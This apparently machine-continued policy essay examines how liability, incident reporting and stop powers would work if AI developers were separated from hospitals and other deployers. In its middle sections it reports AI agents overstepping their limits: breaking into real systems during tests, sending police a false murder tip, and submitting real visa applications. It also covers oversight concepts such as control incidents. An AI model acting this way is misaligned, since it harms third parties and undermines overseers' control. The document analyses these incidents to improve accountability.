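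The hospital can stop the harm by switching off the alarm or the dictation. Buying a different alarm might not help, because the new one would read the same faulty records. Only the dictation developer can repair its model, and it has little reason to withdraw an update that most customers like. If a patient sues the hospital, the hospital may blame the alarm, and the alarm's developer may blame the dictation. More than one of them can be partly at fault, as the track owner and its contractor were at Hatfield. But Hopkins and colleagues expect a lawsuit to be fairly straightforward if someone can trace the error and identify everyone involved.

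In their version of vertical integration, a single company owns both models and the records system, while the hospital stays independent. The company knows about every update, can try each one at a few hospitals first, and can reverse it without asking anybody. However, it will tend to fix whatever bothers most of its customers, so a problem with some doctors' accents may have to wait. The hospital may be unable to drop the dictation without dropping the whole package. The patient has only one supplier to sue, but that supplier holds the evidence and can still blame how the hospital set up the system.

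If an AI developer owned the hospital that used its model, it could not shift blame to a separate hospital when a patient was harmed. The patient would not have to prove which part of the system had failed, because one company would be responsible for all of them. But no independent hospital could demand the developer's logs or testify against it, and the developer would have more reason to conceal the failure.

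Hopkins and colleagues analyze an invented case rather than measuring real ones. Their most useful suggestion for a separation rule may be that a records vendor independent of the model developer can see both when a model changes and what happens to patients afterwards. Barring developers from controlling patient records might therefore do more to make failures traceable than barring them from controlling hospitals.

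A German ruling in June supports the idea that integration makes responsibility clearer. The court held Google liable for its AI search summaries and rejected the defence that users could check the answers themselves (Schneier, 2026, *AI and Liability*). Google develops the model and runs the search engine, so it could not pass the blame to a supplier.

When developers and deployers are separate companies, courts have to decide how far up the supply chain liability extends. In *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, Hilbert (2026) argues that each company should answer for its own choices, such as the developer's training data and the deployer's safeguards. He thinks American agency law, under which a company answers for those who act on its behalf, works well for deployers but may not cover the company that trained the model. He also says existing law has not settled how to divide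 responsibility among many contributors.

### Who pays for prevention

Liability makes companies pay for harm, which gives them a reason to prevent it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the principle, from Steven Shavell's economic analysis of accident law, that liability should fall on whoever can reduce the harm most cheaply. If several companies can each reduce it, a company that faces no liability may do too little.

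Suppose a failure of the sepsis alarm would do $100 million of harm, and the chance of one this year is 10%. The developer can fix a weakness in the model for $2.5 million, and the hospital can have nurses check the alarm's results for $3 million. Each precaution cuts the chance of failure by four percentage points, which prevents $4 million of harm on average, so both are worth taking. The table shows what the developer and the hospital would each do if they cared only about their own costs. The total includes the cost of the precautions taken and the average harm that remains.

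| Who pays for the harm | Does the developer fix the model? | Does the hospital check the results? | Total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company that owns both | Yes | Yes | $7.5 million |
| The hospital alone | No | Yes | $9 million |
| The developer alone | Yes | No | $8.5 million |
| Both, half each | No | No | $10 million |
| Whichever was careless | Yes | Yes | $7.5 million |

Splitting every loss equally gives the worst result, even though it sounds fair. Each company would pay the full cost of its own precaution but receive only half the benefit, or $2 million, so neither would take precautions. Integration has an advantage here because a single owner gets the whole benefit of both precautions.

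A negligence rule can achieve the same thing without a merger. Under negligence, a company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. This example assumes that a court would expect both precautions, since each costs less than the harm it prevents. If the hospital checks the results but the developer skips the fix, a 6% chance of failure remains, and the developer would owe an average of $6 million in damages. The fix costs it only $2.5 million. The hospital would likewise rather spend $3 million on checks than owe the same $6 million for being the only careless party. Even if both were careless and shared the damages, each would expect to pay $5 million, so either could save money by taking care.

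But a negligence rule leaves some patients without compensation. Even when the developer and the hospital both take care, the chance of failure is 2%, and patients bear that harm themselves. The rule also works only if patients can prove carelessness often enough. If the hospital has done its checks and patients could prove the developer's carelessness in fewer than about 42% of cases, skipping the fix would be cheaper for the developer. Proof may be difficult when the fault lies inside a model that even its developer does not fully understand.

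A contract is another way to get both precautions. If the hospital alone is liable, the fix would save it $4 million on average, so it could offer the developer $3 million to do the work. The hospital's total expected cost would fall from $9 million to $8 million, and the developer would make $500,000 in profit. If the companies share losses equally, they could agree to take both precautions. The developer's expected cost would fall from $5 million to $3.5 million, and the hospital's from $5 million to $4 million.

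These promises are reliable only as far as each side can check them. If the hospital did its part under equal sharing, the developer could cut its own cost from $3.5 million to $3 million by secretly skipping the fix. Companies that do not know about each other, like the dictation and alarm developers in Hopkins and colleagues' example, also cannot make a contract. And when one fix would protect hundreds of hospitals, each may wait for another to pay for it.

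A powerful developer can make matters worse by refusing to negotiate. Hopkins and colleagues warn that developers can impose terms that disclaim responsibility. Contracts also commonly include an indemnity, a promise by one company to cover another's losses. If the hospital indemnifies the developer, the developer no longer has a financial reason to make the fix, even though a court could still find it negligent. The total cost in the example then returns to $9 million, unless the hospital pays for the fix separately.

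Customers who sign such terms can face what the National Law Review calls a "liability squeeze". Courts have begun to let injured people sue AI vendors directly, while vendors write contracts that pass more of the cost to their customers. In July 2024 a federal judge allowed a discrimination lawsuit to proceed against Workday, whose software screens job applicants, on the theory that Workday acted as an agent of the employers using its software. A vendor that loses such a case may still be able to recover the cost from its customer.

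### Companies that cannot pay

All these calculations assume that the company at fault has enough money to pay the damages. Suppose the liable hospital has only $60 million. It can't lose more than that, so each precaution is worth $2.4 million to it. It won't spend $3 million on checks, and it won't pay the developer $2.5 million for the fix. The total cost goes back up to $10 million. Patients bear $4 million of that on average, because a failure would leave $40 million of damages unpaid.

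AI companies can run out of money too. Character.AI, which runs a chatbot service, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. According to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*, it had faced several lawsuits from families who claimed their teenagers had died by suicide or harmed themselves after using the service. People with claims against a bankrupt company usually share what is left with its other creditors.

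A frontier developer is likely to have more money than most hospitals, which is a reason to let it own them, but patients harmed at a hospital it owns may not be able to claim that money. Courts generally treat a subsidiary as a separate company and make the parent pay its debts only in exceptional cases, such as fraud. If a developer put its hospital in a subsidiary with $60 million, and only the subsidiary was liable, liability would give the whole group as little reason to take precautions as it gives an independent hospital with $60 million. Patients could still sue the parent for its own carelessness in building the model, and the parent would lose customers in a scandal, so the subsidiary would only partly protect it.

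A government could require every operator, whoever owns it, to hold enough capital or insurance. *Delegation Rights* (2026) suggests a similar rule for AI agents that act for people on other companies' platforms, under which providers of high-risk agents might have to carry insurance or post a bond before they could be certified. A separation rule would need a safeguard like this because a developer ordered to sell its hospitals might sell them to a buyer with little money.

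Another remedy is joint and several liability, under which an injured person can collect the full damages from any defendant partly at fault. That defendant then has to recover the others' shares from them. Patients of a bankrupt hospital would be paid in full if they could show that a wealthy developer shared the blame. But a developer only 1% at fault might have to pay almost everything, which could make it reluctant to supply poorer hospitals.

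### Colorado's rule for dividing fault

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* claims that no jurisdiction has deliberately allocated liability along the AI chain. Colorado is at least a partial exception. Its *Senate Bill 26-189*, which the governor approved on 14 May 2026, covers software that materially influences decisions about jobs, housing, loans, insurance, health care and some other services. It applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027.

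If such a decision breaks the state's discrimination laws, the court must divide responsibility between the developer and the deployer according to their fault. For example, if a bank's loan software unlawfully rejected an applicant because of her race and a court awarded her $100,000, a developer that was 40% at fault would normally owe $40,000 and the bank $60,000. The Act creates no new joint and several liability, so if the bank went bankrupt, she could lose its share unless another law let her collect it from the developer.

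Under the Act, each company's share of a loss depends on its conduct, so a developer that tested its software carefully can expect a smaller share. This gives developers a reason to test that splitting every loss equally would weaken. The Act also voids any contract term that would make one company pay for the other's unlawful discrimination, although companies may still buy insurance.

The developer has one broad defence, because it is liable only if the deployer used the software in a way the developer intended, advertised or agreed to. The company behind a general-purpose chatbot could say that it never offered the chatbot for judging loans, much as a provider under the EU's AI Act can rule out high-risk uses in advance. Colorado also lets a deployer indemnify the developer for such unintended uses, provided the developer has supplied the documents that state law requires.

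Under the Act, a developer must give deployers documents that describe the software's known limitations and the circumstances in which they should not use it. A company that builds software only for itself and its affiliates does not count as a developer, so it does not have to write these documents, though it remains liable as a deployer. If the developer and deployer are separate companies, a rejected applicant could use the documents to show what each of them knew.

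Colorado's rule is narrower than the law it replaced. According to the law firm Krieg DeVault, the earlier law would have required both developers and deployers to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, and the new Act drops that duty. The Act also exempts hospitals from most of its notice and record-keeping rules. Its rule on fault covers only discrimination, so it would not decide who pays for a missed case of sepsis that didn't involve discrimination.

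### Whom jurors blame

American juries often decide how much each party was at fault, and some jurors may want to blame the AI itself. An AI system cannot be sued or pay damages, so Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens to that blame. They gave each of 199 people in the United States two of four stories about accidents involving generative AI. In one story, an author's manuscript leaks after an editor gives it to an AI system.

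The participants first divided fault between the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person using it, and the AI. The researchers then told them that an AI system cannot bear legal fault and asked them to divide it again among the other three. Finally, the researchers explained the rules for converting fault into payments, and participants could adjust their answers while a calculator showed how much each party would pay.

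About 36% of participants blamed the AI in at least one story. One of them first put 15% of the fault for the leaked manuscript on the AI, 10% on the author, 40% on the deployer and 35% on the editor. After being told to exclude the AI, this person put 25% on the author, 30% on the deployer and 45% on the editor. If the author had lost $100,000, she could recover at most $75,000 under a common American rule. If the AI's 15% had all gone to the deployer, she could have recovered $90,000.

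In 73% of the verdicts that had blamed the AI, some of the AI's share of the blame moved to the victim or the user. But that figure includes verdicts from people who scaled up everyone's share in proportion. When Nguyen and colleagues allowed for this, the figure fell to 27%. Which figure matters more depends on whether the deployer should answer for everything its AI does, as an employer usually answers for an employee at work.

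Nguyen and colleagues conclude that joint and several liability should apply to careless deployers and users of generative AI. Under that rule, a victim could collect from the deployer even if the jury had moved the AI's blame to a user with no money. The rule would not help when the blame moved only to the victim, as it did in 24% of the verdicts that had blamed the AI. The experiment gave little sign that jurors would invent fault to make a rich company pay. After participants learned about rules under which a small change in fault could greatly change the payout, only 10 of 258 verdicts crossed the relevant threshold, compared with 3 of 131 among participants who had not learned about them.

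None of the stories had a developer separate from the deployer, because Nguyen and colleagues assumed that two such companies would settle the matter by contract. The study therefore did not test whether jurors would hold a developer and a hospital more strictly accountable if they were separate. A second company might take some of the blame that would otherwise fall on the patient, or give jurors another reason to think the hospital had done nothing wrong. Unlike real jurors, the participants also did not discuss the cases with each other.

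### Strict liability

Some people want developers to pay for harm even when they have been careful, a rule called strict liability. Kahn's *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* (2026) compares it to the rule in many places that someone who keeps a tiger is responsible for anyone it hurts. Supporters argue that strict liability would move risk from society to the companies that profit from AI (Factkeepers, *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI*, 2026). In the sepsis example, it would compensate the patients who get nothing under negligence because everyone took care, and they would not have to prove what the developer should have done differently.

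The idea gained support in autumn 2026 after a series of incidents with AI agents. In one, an internal Anthropic agent tried to fill in visa applications and sent the Philadelphia police a false murder tip. Several US senators from both parties pushed to impose civil and criminal liability for misuse on the makers and users of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

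The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios, for *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), that American courts probably won't impose strict liability on AI makers under current law if they consider AI socially useful. He thinks negligence liability can still push companies towards better testing, as it has in computer security, though negligence is harder to prove while standards of reasonable care are still forming. Even the "strict" liability that Americans already apply to products is often not very strict. *How Should AI Liability Work* explains that since 1998 influential guidance for judges has assessed design defects by weighing a product's risks against its usefulness, which is closer to negligence.

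Nguyen and colleagues note that the European Union will apply strict product liability to AI released on or after 9 December 2026, and that companies liable for the same damage can be held jointly and severally liable. Ball, by contrast, proposes protecting certified developers in the United States. He also considers a weaker version in which courts would presume that a developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise.

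Strict liability, like other liability rules, is limited when the harm is larger than a company can pay for. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, which supports strict liability for powerful AI, gives the example of a system that kills a million people. The damages would bankrupt the developer and exceed any plausible insurance, so the threat of paying them would not fully reflect the danger. This limit applies whether or not the developer also runs high-stakes deployers such as hospitals.

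Kahn also worries that strict liability might not work, could hold back open-source AI, and might push AI companies into their customers' industries. The last of these would make a separation rule harder to sustain. In the sepsis example, a developer that has to pay for every failure will fix its model, but an independent hospital that never pays has no reason to check the results. The developer would pay the hospital $3 million for checks that save the developer $4 million. If it can't tell whether the nurses do the checks, it may prefer to buy the hospital and manage the nurses itself.

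Other changes in the industry could have the same effect. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) predict in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that as AI makes most work cheap, profits will go to companies that can check the results and insure customers against failure. A developer that already has to pay when its sepsis alarm fails might sell sepsis care instead of software.

A separation rule would stop the developer from buying the hospital, but it would not get the nurses to do the checks. A government could do that by making the hospital pay for failures when it was careless and the developer pay for all others. The hospital would then spend $3 million on checks to avoid a larger bill. The developer would still fix its model, because that would cut its average payments from $6 million to $2 million. The total cost would be $7.5 million, the same as under a single owner, and patients would receive compensation.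 Hospitals would probably pay part of the developer's costs through a higher price for the alarm.

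## Who reports incidents

A court can divide liability for a missed case of sepsis only after someone notices that the AI alarm failed and reports it outside the organisation. Supporters of separation expect an independent hospital to report failures that a developer would rather hide. Opponents reply that the hospital may never realise the model failed, because only the developer has the model's logs and knows about recent updates.

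Both predictions can be right, since a report needs someone who recognises the failure and is willing to disclose it. Suppose a developer that owns its hospital recognises 80% of the alarm's serious failures but reports only 40% of those. The regulator then learns of 32% of failures. If the two separate, the hospital might recognise 30% of failures and report 60% of those, while the developer recognises 40% and reports 40% of those. If each acts independently, the regulator learns of roughly 31%, so separation does not improve reporting. But if the hospital gets enough of the developer's data to recognise half of the failures, the figure rises to roughly 41%. It would fall again if each company left the reporting to the other.

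### Who tells whom in four industries

American regulators already collect reports from both the makers and the operators of dangerous equipment.

| Industry | What the maker reports | What the operator reports |
|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | Deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions, to the FDA, usually within 30 days | Hospitals report deaths to the FDA and the maker, and serious injuries to the maker, within 10 working days |
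| Nuclear power | Defects that could create a substantial safety hazard, to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, within two days of a responsible officer learning of them | Plant events, to the same commission, within one to eight hours for urgent ones and in writing within 60 days |
| Aviation | Listed failures and defects, to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), within 24 hours of confirming them | Airlines report mechanical failures to the FAA within about four days, and crews can report confidentially to NASA |
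| Automated driving | Crashes, to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), within five days for the most serious | The same crashes, under the same order |

Under the medical rules, some failures of a sepsis alarm regulated as a device could go unreported. If the alarm stays silent but a nurse spots the infection in time, the hospital has no duty to report because nobody was hurt. The maker must report a malfunction that could kill someone if it happened again, but it may not learn of this one unless the nurse reports it.

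Nuclear suppliers face the opposite difficulty, because they may find a flaw in a valve without knowing what the valve does in each power station. A supplier that cannot judge whether the flaw is dangerous must tell its customers within five working days, so that they can judge for themselves. AI developers could have a similar duty. A developer that found its model misreading some medical terms would have to warn hospitals even if it did not know whether any of them used the model to look for sepsis.

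Aviation's confidential reporting system grew out of a failure to pass on a warning. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United crew had misread the same landing instructions and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots never heard about it. The FAA set up a reporting programme in 1975 and soon found that pilots did not trust the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA took over the reports the following year. NASA removes names and other identifying details before sharing what it learns. A pilot who reports an accidental violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, but the protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

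This gives aviation a second source of incident reports without requiring a separate company. A nurse at a developer-owned hospital could use a similar channel to report that an alarm had failed to sound without asking her manager, but she would still have to recognise the failure herself.

The reporting rules for automated driving depend least on the maker and operator being separate companies. NHTSA's 2021 order covers both, but a robotaxi company often fills both roles, so a single firm may write the only company report of a crash. Police officers, passengers and other drivers can still see that the crash happened.

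### When both sides stay quiet

Before 1990, federal law did not require American hospitals to report medical device failures. The General Accounting Office, which investigates for Congress, estimated in 1986 that fewer than 1% of device problems in hospitals reached the FDA. Congress responded by giving hospitals the reporting duties they have now.

When hospitals and manufacturers share a duty to report incidents, both can fail to do it, as happened in the 2010s with duodenoscopes, the flexible tubes that doctors pass down the throat into the small intestine. The devices were so hard to clean that bacteria could survive even when staff followed the instructions. *Preventable Tragedies* (2016), a report by the Democratic staff of the Senate health committee, linked them to at least 250 infections worldwide between 2012 and 2015. It found no sign that any American hospital with an outbreak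 had sent the manufacturer the required form. The largest manufacturer, Olympus, pleaded guilty in 2018 to selling the devices after failing to file required reports about infections in Europe, and paid $85 million.

The hospitals and Olympus had different owners, but both had reasons to keep quiet. An infection could look like the hospital's own failure to clean the device, just as a missed case of sepsis could look like the hospital's poor choice of alarm threshold. An independent hospital is therefore most willing to report when the supplier is clearly at fault.

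Overlapping duties can also confuse people who mean to comply. In 2011 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's inspector general found that the operators of more than a quarter of American reactors routinely did not report defective parts unless the defect had also caused a reportable event. They had misunderstood how the rule on reporting defects related to the rule on reporting events.

A maker can also withhold information that an independent operator needs to report a fault. In 2017 Boeing discovered that a cockpit warning did not work on most of its 737 MAX aircraft. The warning was supposed to tell pilots when two sensors gave different readings of the angle between the wings and the oncoming air. Boeing decided that the fault did not affect safety and planned to fix it in a later software update. It told airlines and the FAA only after a 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018. The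 airlines had good reason to report the fault but did not know about it until then.

These cases show that a separate operator is a weak safeguard if it shares the blame or lacks the information the maker has, though they do not show that companies that both make and operate a system report more incidents.

### Cruise and Waymo

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, developed driving software and ran a robotaxi service with it. On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her and stopped. Then, with the woman trapped underneath, it tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

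Cruise met regulators the next day. More than 100 of its employees already knew about the dragging, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate. Cruise's representatives did not mention it. They planned to rely on a video of the crash to show it, but a poor internet connection interrupted the video in some of the meetings. Cruise also left the dragging out of its first written reports to NHTSA. California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, said it had learned about the dragging from another government agency.

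Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, and did not find that Cruise's leaders had set out to deceive them. But in November 2024 Cruise admitted in an agreement with federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence an investigation. It paid a $500,000 fine, in addition to a $1.5 million penalty from NHTSA. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December.

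Supporters of separation can argue that an independent taxi company using Cruise's software would have told the full story and blamed the software. It might have, if it had its own copy of the video. But it would also have risked losing its permits and passengers, a strong reason to say as little as Cruise did. A confidential channel might have worked better, because it would have given any of those 100 employees a way to report the incident.

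Waymo, which also develops and operates its own taxis, has been much more open. It publishes its crash data and mileage, and labels crashes so that outsiders can match them with the reports filed with NHTSA. Kusano and colleagues (2025), who worked for Waymo, compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving in the same cities. They found that the driverless cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

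Readers need not rely entirely on Waymo's own reports, because people also file insurance claims. Di Lillo and colleagues (2024), a team from Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, found that Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than the human benchmark over 25.3 million miles. The claims came from people who wanted compensation and had no reason to protect Waymo.

Waymo's record shows that a developer-operator can publish useful safety data, though good results are the easiest kind to publish. In autumn 2025 the school district in Austin, Texas, which had cameras on its buses, complained that Waymo's cars had illegally passed its stopped school buses 19 times since the start of the school year. Nobody had been hurt, so a system that collected only crash reports would have missed the pattern. Waymo recalled its software in December. Having its own evidence allowed the district to do what supporters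 of separation hope an independent deployer would do, even though it didn't run the taxis.

Few outsiders have a camera on a hospital's sepsis alarm, so a developer that ran hospitals would be harder to check than Waymo.

### Reporting duties for AI

The European Union's AI Act is the only main law on frontier AI that requires deployers, as well as developers, to report incidents. The table shows who must report to whom.

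| Law | Who must report | To whom | Deadline | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems | The provider first, then other suppliers and the authorities | Immediately after identifying a serious incident | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | The national authority where the incident happened | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | In practice, with the high-risk rules |
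| EU, Article 55 | Providers of the most advanced models | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay | Since August 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if people are in imminent danger | Since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | A state office | 72 hours | From January 2027 |

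Under Article 73, a provider must report once it has established a link between its system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. A provider that also runs the hospital could establish this more easily, since it can compare the alarm's logs with the patient's notes without requesting either from another organization. A reluctant provider could also delay its report by continuing to investigate, although the outer deadlines run from when it becomes aware of the serious incident. For medical devices, the article covers only violations of fundamental rights, because EU device law already requires manufacturers to report deaths and serious injuries.

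Article 55 sets no fixed deadline for reporting incidents, but companies that sign a voluntary code of practice promise a first report within two days of a serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five days of a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days of a death, and 15 days of other serious harm.

California's law covers a narrower set of events. A developer must report harm from a catastrophic risk, a loss of control that injures or kills someone, stolen or altered model weights that lead to injury or death, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape its controls. The state must also give the public a way to report, which a nurse could use, but her hospital has no duty to report. The law would not cover a typical missed case of sepsis, in which an alarm fails to sound and one patient dies, because that is neither a catastrophe nor a loss of control.

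Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, according to *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* by ARI, an AI policy group. ARI argues that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate for the risks it creates. If so, a regulator may first learn that a developer's practices were inadequate from an incident report.

Separating developers from hospitals would change little under the American state laws, which require the developer to report incidents no matter who owns the hospital. It would change more in Europe, because a hospital's first report under Article 26 would no longer go to its own parent company.

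### What Anthropic found in its logs

Most of the AI incidents disclosed in 2026 began inside developers or during tests of their models, before any hospital or bank was involved. On 30 July, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had broken into real computer systems in three incidents during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to a misconfiguration in an outside company's test environment, which let the models reach the internet.

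A second company was therefore already involved, but the incidents were discovered when Anthropic scanned about 141,000 of its own transcripts. According to SecurityWeek, that review missed a batch, which Anthropic found in August while collecting material for METR, an independent organisation investigating the incidents. The batch contained a fourth break-in, from January, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic eventually searched 481 million transcripts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

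This is good evidence for the prediction that recognising an incident depends on the developer's data. But METR's investigation also mattered, because Anthropic found the missing batch while preparing to show its records to an outsider.

Two more disclosures followed in October. At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July, a Claude Haiku 4.5 model had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder and offered to help with the case. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) explains that the model was making up example tasks and carrying them out on randomly chosen web pages. Anthropic had told it not to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but had not told it to avoid forms. Anthropic found the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October.

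The police called the delay "unacceptable". Of the 81 days between the tip and the warning, 72 passed before Anthropic noticed what had happened. A strict deadline that started on discovery could have saved at most nine days. Anthropic could have saved the other 72 only by monitoring its agents better while they worked. The police had the tip all along, but their system had marked it as spam, and nothing in the message identified its author as an AI.

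The other case involved applications for American visas. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted that instead. It filed one application in May and 19 in August, all incomplete. Anthropic told the department on 8 October. The department did not process any of the applications and said nobody had compromised its systems.

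A ban on developers owning hospitals or banks would not have led to either incident being reported earlier. Anthropic was using its own models in its own work, so there was no outside deployer to separate from it. The same is true of any internal deployment, including one that causes much more harm than a false tip.

Someone else can still report what happens in a test if they run it. On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, disclosed that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's cybersecurity testing. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access. It knew what the model was supposed to do and had no model to sell, so it was a better second reporter than the Philadelphia police could be.

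### The White House order

The Trump administration reacted on 9 October. Its new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told all AI companies to disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm, according to *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026). The task force's leaders said the process was "not optional", but did not say what would happen to a company that ignored it. Kahn calls this the closest the administration had come to imposing a requirement on AI developers.

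The details of incident reporting have stayed largely voluntary. At its first official meeting on 15 October, the task force assigned Emil Michael, a senior defence official, to build a reporting system. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that officials did not discuss new laws or rules.

Three federal agencies, NIST, NSA and CISA, published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) the next day. It defines a "control incident" as a significant action that nobody instructed an AI agent to take and that breaks the limits its operator set. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. A hacker who tricks a model into misbehaving does not cause a control incident, because the model is following the hacker's instructions. The guidance also covers near-misses, which could include a case where an AI agent used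 as an alarm ignored its limits and failed to sound, but a nurse made up for the failure. An ordinary prediction error would not count.

The definition is much broader than California's. The visa applications look like a control incident, though they injured nobody and probably did not have to be reported under California law. NIST, NSA and CISA also advise developers to give affected outsiders a way to report problems to them. That would help someone like a Philadelphia detective only if he suspected that an AI had written to him.

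Hoefer points out that a candid report, one that explains what engineers knew and which safeguard failed, is useful to other developers but also to anyone suing the company. In October the administration's task force threatened companies that kept quiet about incidents. In November its officials instead urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for at least the next 12 months so that AI companies would report serious incidents, according to an anonymous official quoted in 金融界's *白宫呼吁放宽责任追究 鼓励AI企业上报安全事件* (2026).

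The November proposal resembles NASA's system for protecting pilots who report incidents, but has weaker safeguards. NASA protects individuals who make honest mistakes, excludes accidents, and acts as an intermediary between pilots and the regulator. The proposal would protect companies, and its limits on regulators' powers would not stop private lawsuits. It could still bring in reports that a threat that carries no penalties would not, but companies that expect protection have less reason to prevent incidents.

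At the same meeting on 12 November, the task force also discussed how to get operators of critical infrastructure, who are on the deployers' side of the boundary, to report AI-powered cyberattacks without fear of legal consequences, according to The Express Tribune's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026). EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026) lists banking, energy and emergency services among the industries concerned. The law that supports sharing information about cyberattacks was due to expire in December, according to Constantin's *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (2026).

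The duties of banks and power companies are less clear when their own AI fails than when they are victims of someone else's. The October guidance is mainly for organisations that train or test AI agents and "may also apply" to those that deploy them. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists the division of responsibilities between developers, deployers and users among the subjects that still need work. If a hospital's AI agent ordered the wrong drug without being instructed to, and the agent counted as a medical device, device rules might require a report. Otherwise, the federal guidance would let the hospital decide whether to tell the developer or the government.

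## Who can monitor, restrict and stop a deployed model

A report about a faulty sepsis alarm helps later patients only if someone acts on it. The hospital can switch the alarm off, the developer can repair or withdraw the model behind it, and a regulator may be able to order one of them to act. Under structural separation, different companies would hold the first two powers.

### What each party can see and do

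| Party | What it can see | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Its own test results and, if it can scan the data, patterns across many customers | Retrain the model or add filters and, if it controls the hosting, withdraw a version or cut off a customer |
| Hospital or other deployer | What happened to patients, how staff used the alarm, and near misses | Switch the alarm off, change its threshold, make a doctor confirm its advice, or change supplier |
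| Sector regulator | Records and inspections of the hospitals or banks it oversees | Restrict or close a hospital's service, but rarely give orders to a developer |

Suppose a model makes a dangerous mistake on one chart in 10,000, and 500 hospitals each run 2,000 charts a month through it. Each hospital would encounter the mistake about once every five months and would probably attribute it to bad luck. Across all 500, there would be about 100 mistakes a month. The developer could spot that pattern, but only if the hospitals told it which patients had turned out to have sepsis, because its logs record only what the model wrote. A developer that owned some of the hospitals would get that information from them but would still have to ask the rest.

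What a developer can restrict depends on who hosts the model. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic protects the commercial version of Claude by training the model to behave well, running automatic safeguards that can step in during a conversation, and making customers agree to a usage policy. On military systems, Anthropic can't intervene during a conversation, so it has to rely on the training and the contract.

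Safeguards designed for the general public can also obstruct specialists. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests. The agency knew why it was asking, but it needed Anthropic and its partners to fix the problem.

A person who sees a fault and has an off switch may still lack the authority to use it. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes technical control, the ability to stop a system, from institutional control. Institutional control requires identifiable people who have the information, authority, independence and time to decide to stop the system, and who are accountable if they fail to. The paper calls for every developer and deployer to state publicly who inside the organisation can say no and who outside it checks the decision. A good statement includes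 a named person, a date, a number that others can measure, and a stop that someone has used or tested. For a sepsis alarm, the hospital might name the doctor who may switch it off at 3 a.m. and say when the ward last practised working without it.

One model for refusal rights is the cord on a Toyota assembly line, which any worker can pull to stop production without being punished. A developer that owned a hospital could give its nurses the same right, so refusal rights do not require separate companies. But the nurses would have to trust the developer not to punish them when the fault was in its own product. The director of an independent hospital does not need that assurance, because the director does not work for the developer.

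### Anthropic and the Department of War

The best-documented disagreement between a model's developer and a separate operator is over the American military's use of Anthropic's Claude. Defence and intelligence agencies have used the model since 2024. The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, later received a special version with looser terms than the commercial one, but the contract still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses".

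Anthropic based its refusal partly on what it knew about the model. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how serious a mistake could be. He also argued that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. He said Anthropic was not second-guessing military operations, and he repeatedly offered to help the department switch to another supplier.

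The department's objection was about who makes military decisions. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, said no supplier could have a veto. Emil Michael, the official who negotiated with Amodei, said Anthropic's leaders had told him the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. If so, the objection is strong, because a commander can't wait for a software company's approval. After an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation, Michael also feared that Anthropic might disable its software. Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the department he had no objection to Claude's use in that operation.

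The dispute then moved quickly:

- **24 February 2026:** Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the clause. He threatened either to label it a supply chain risk or to force it to provide its services without the limits.
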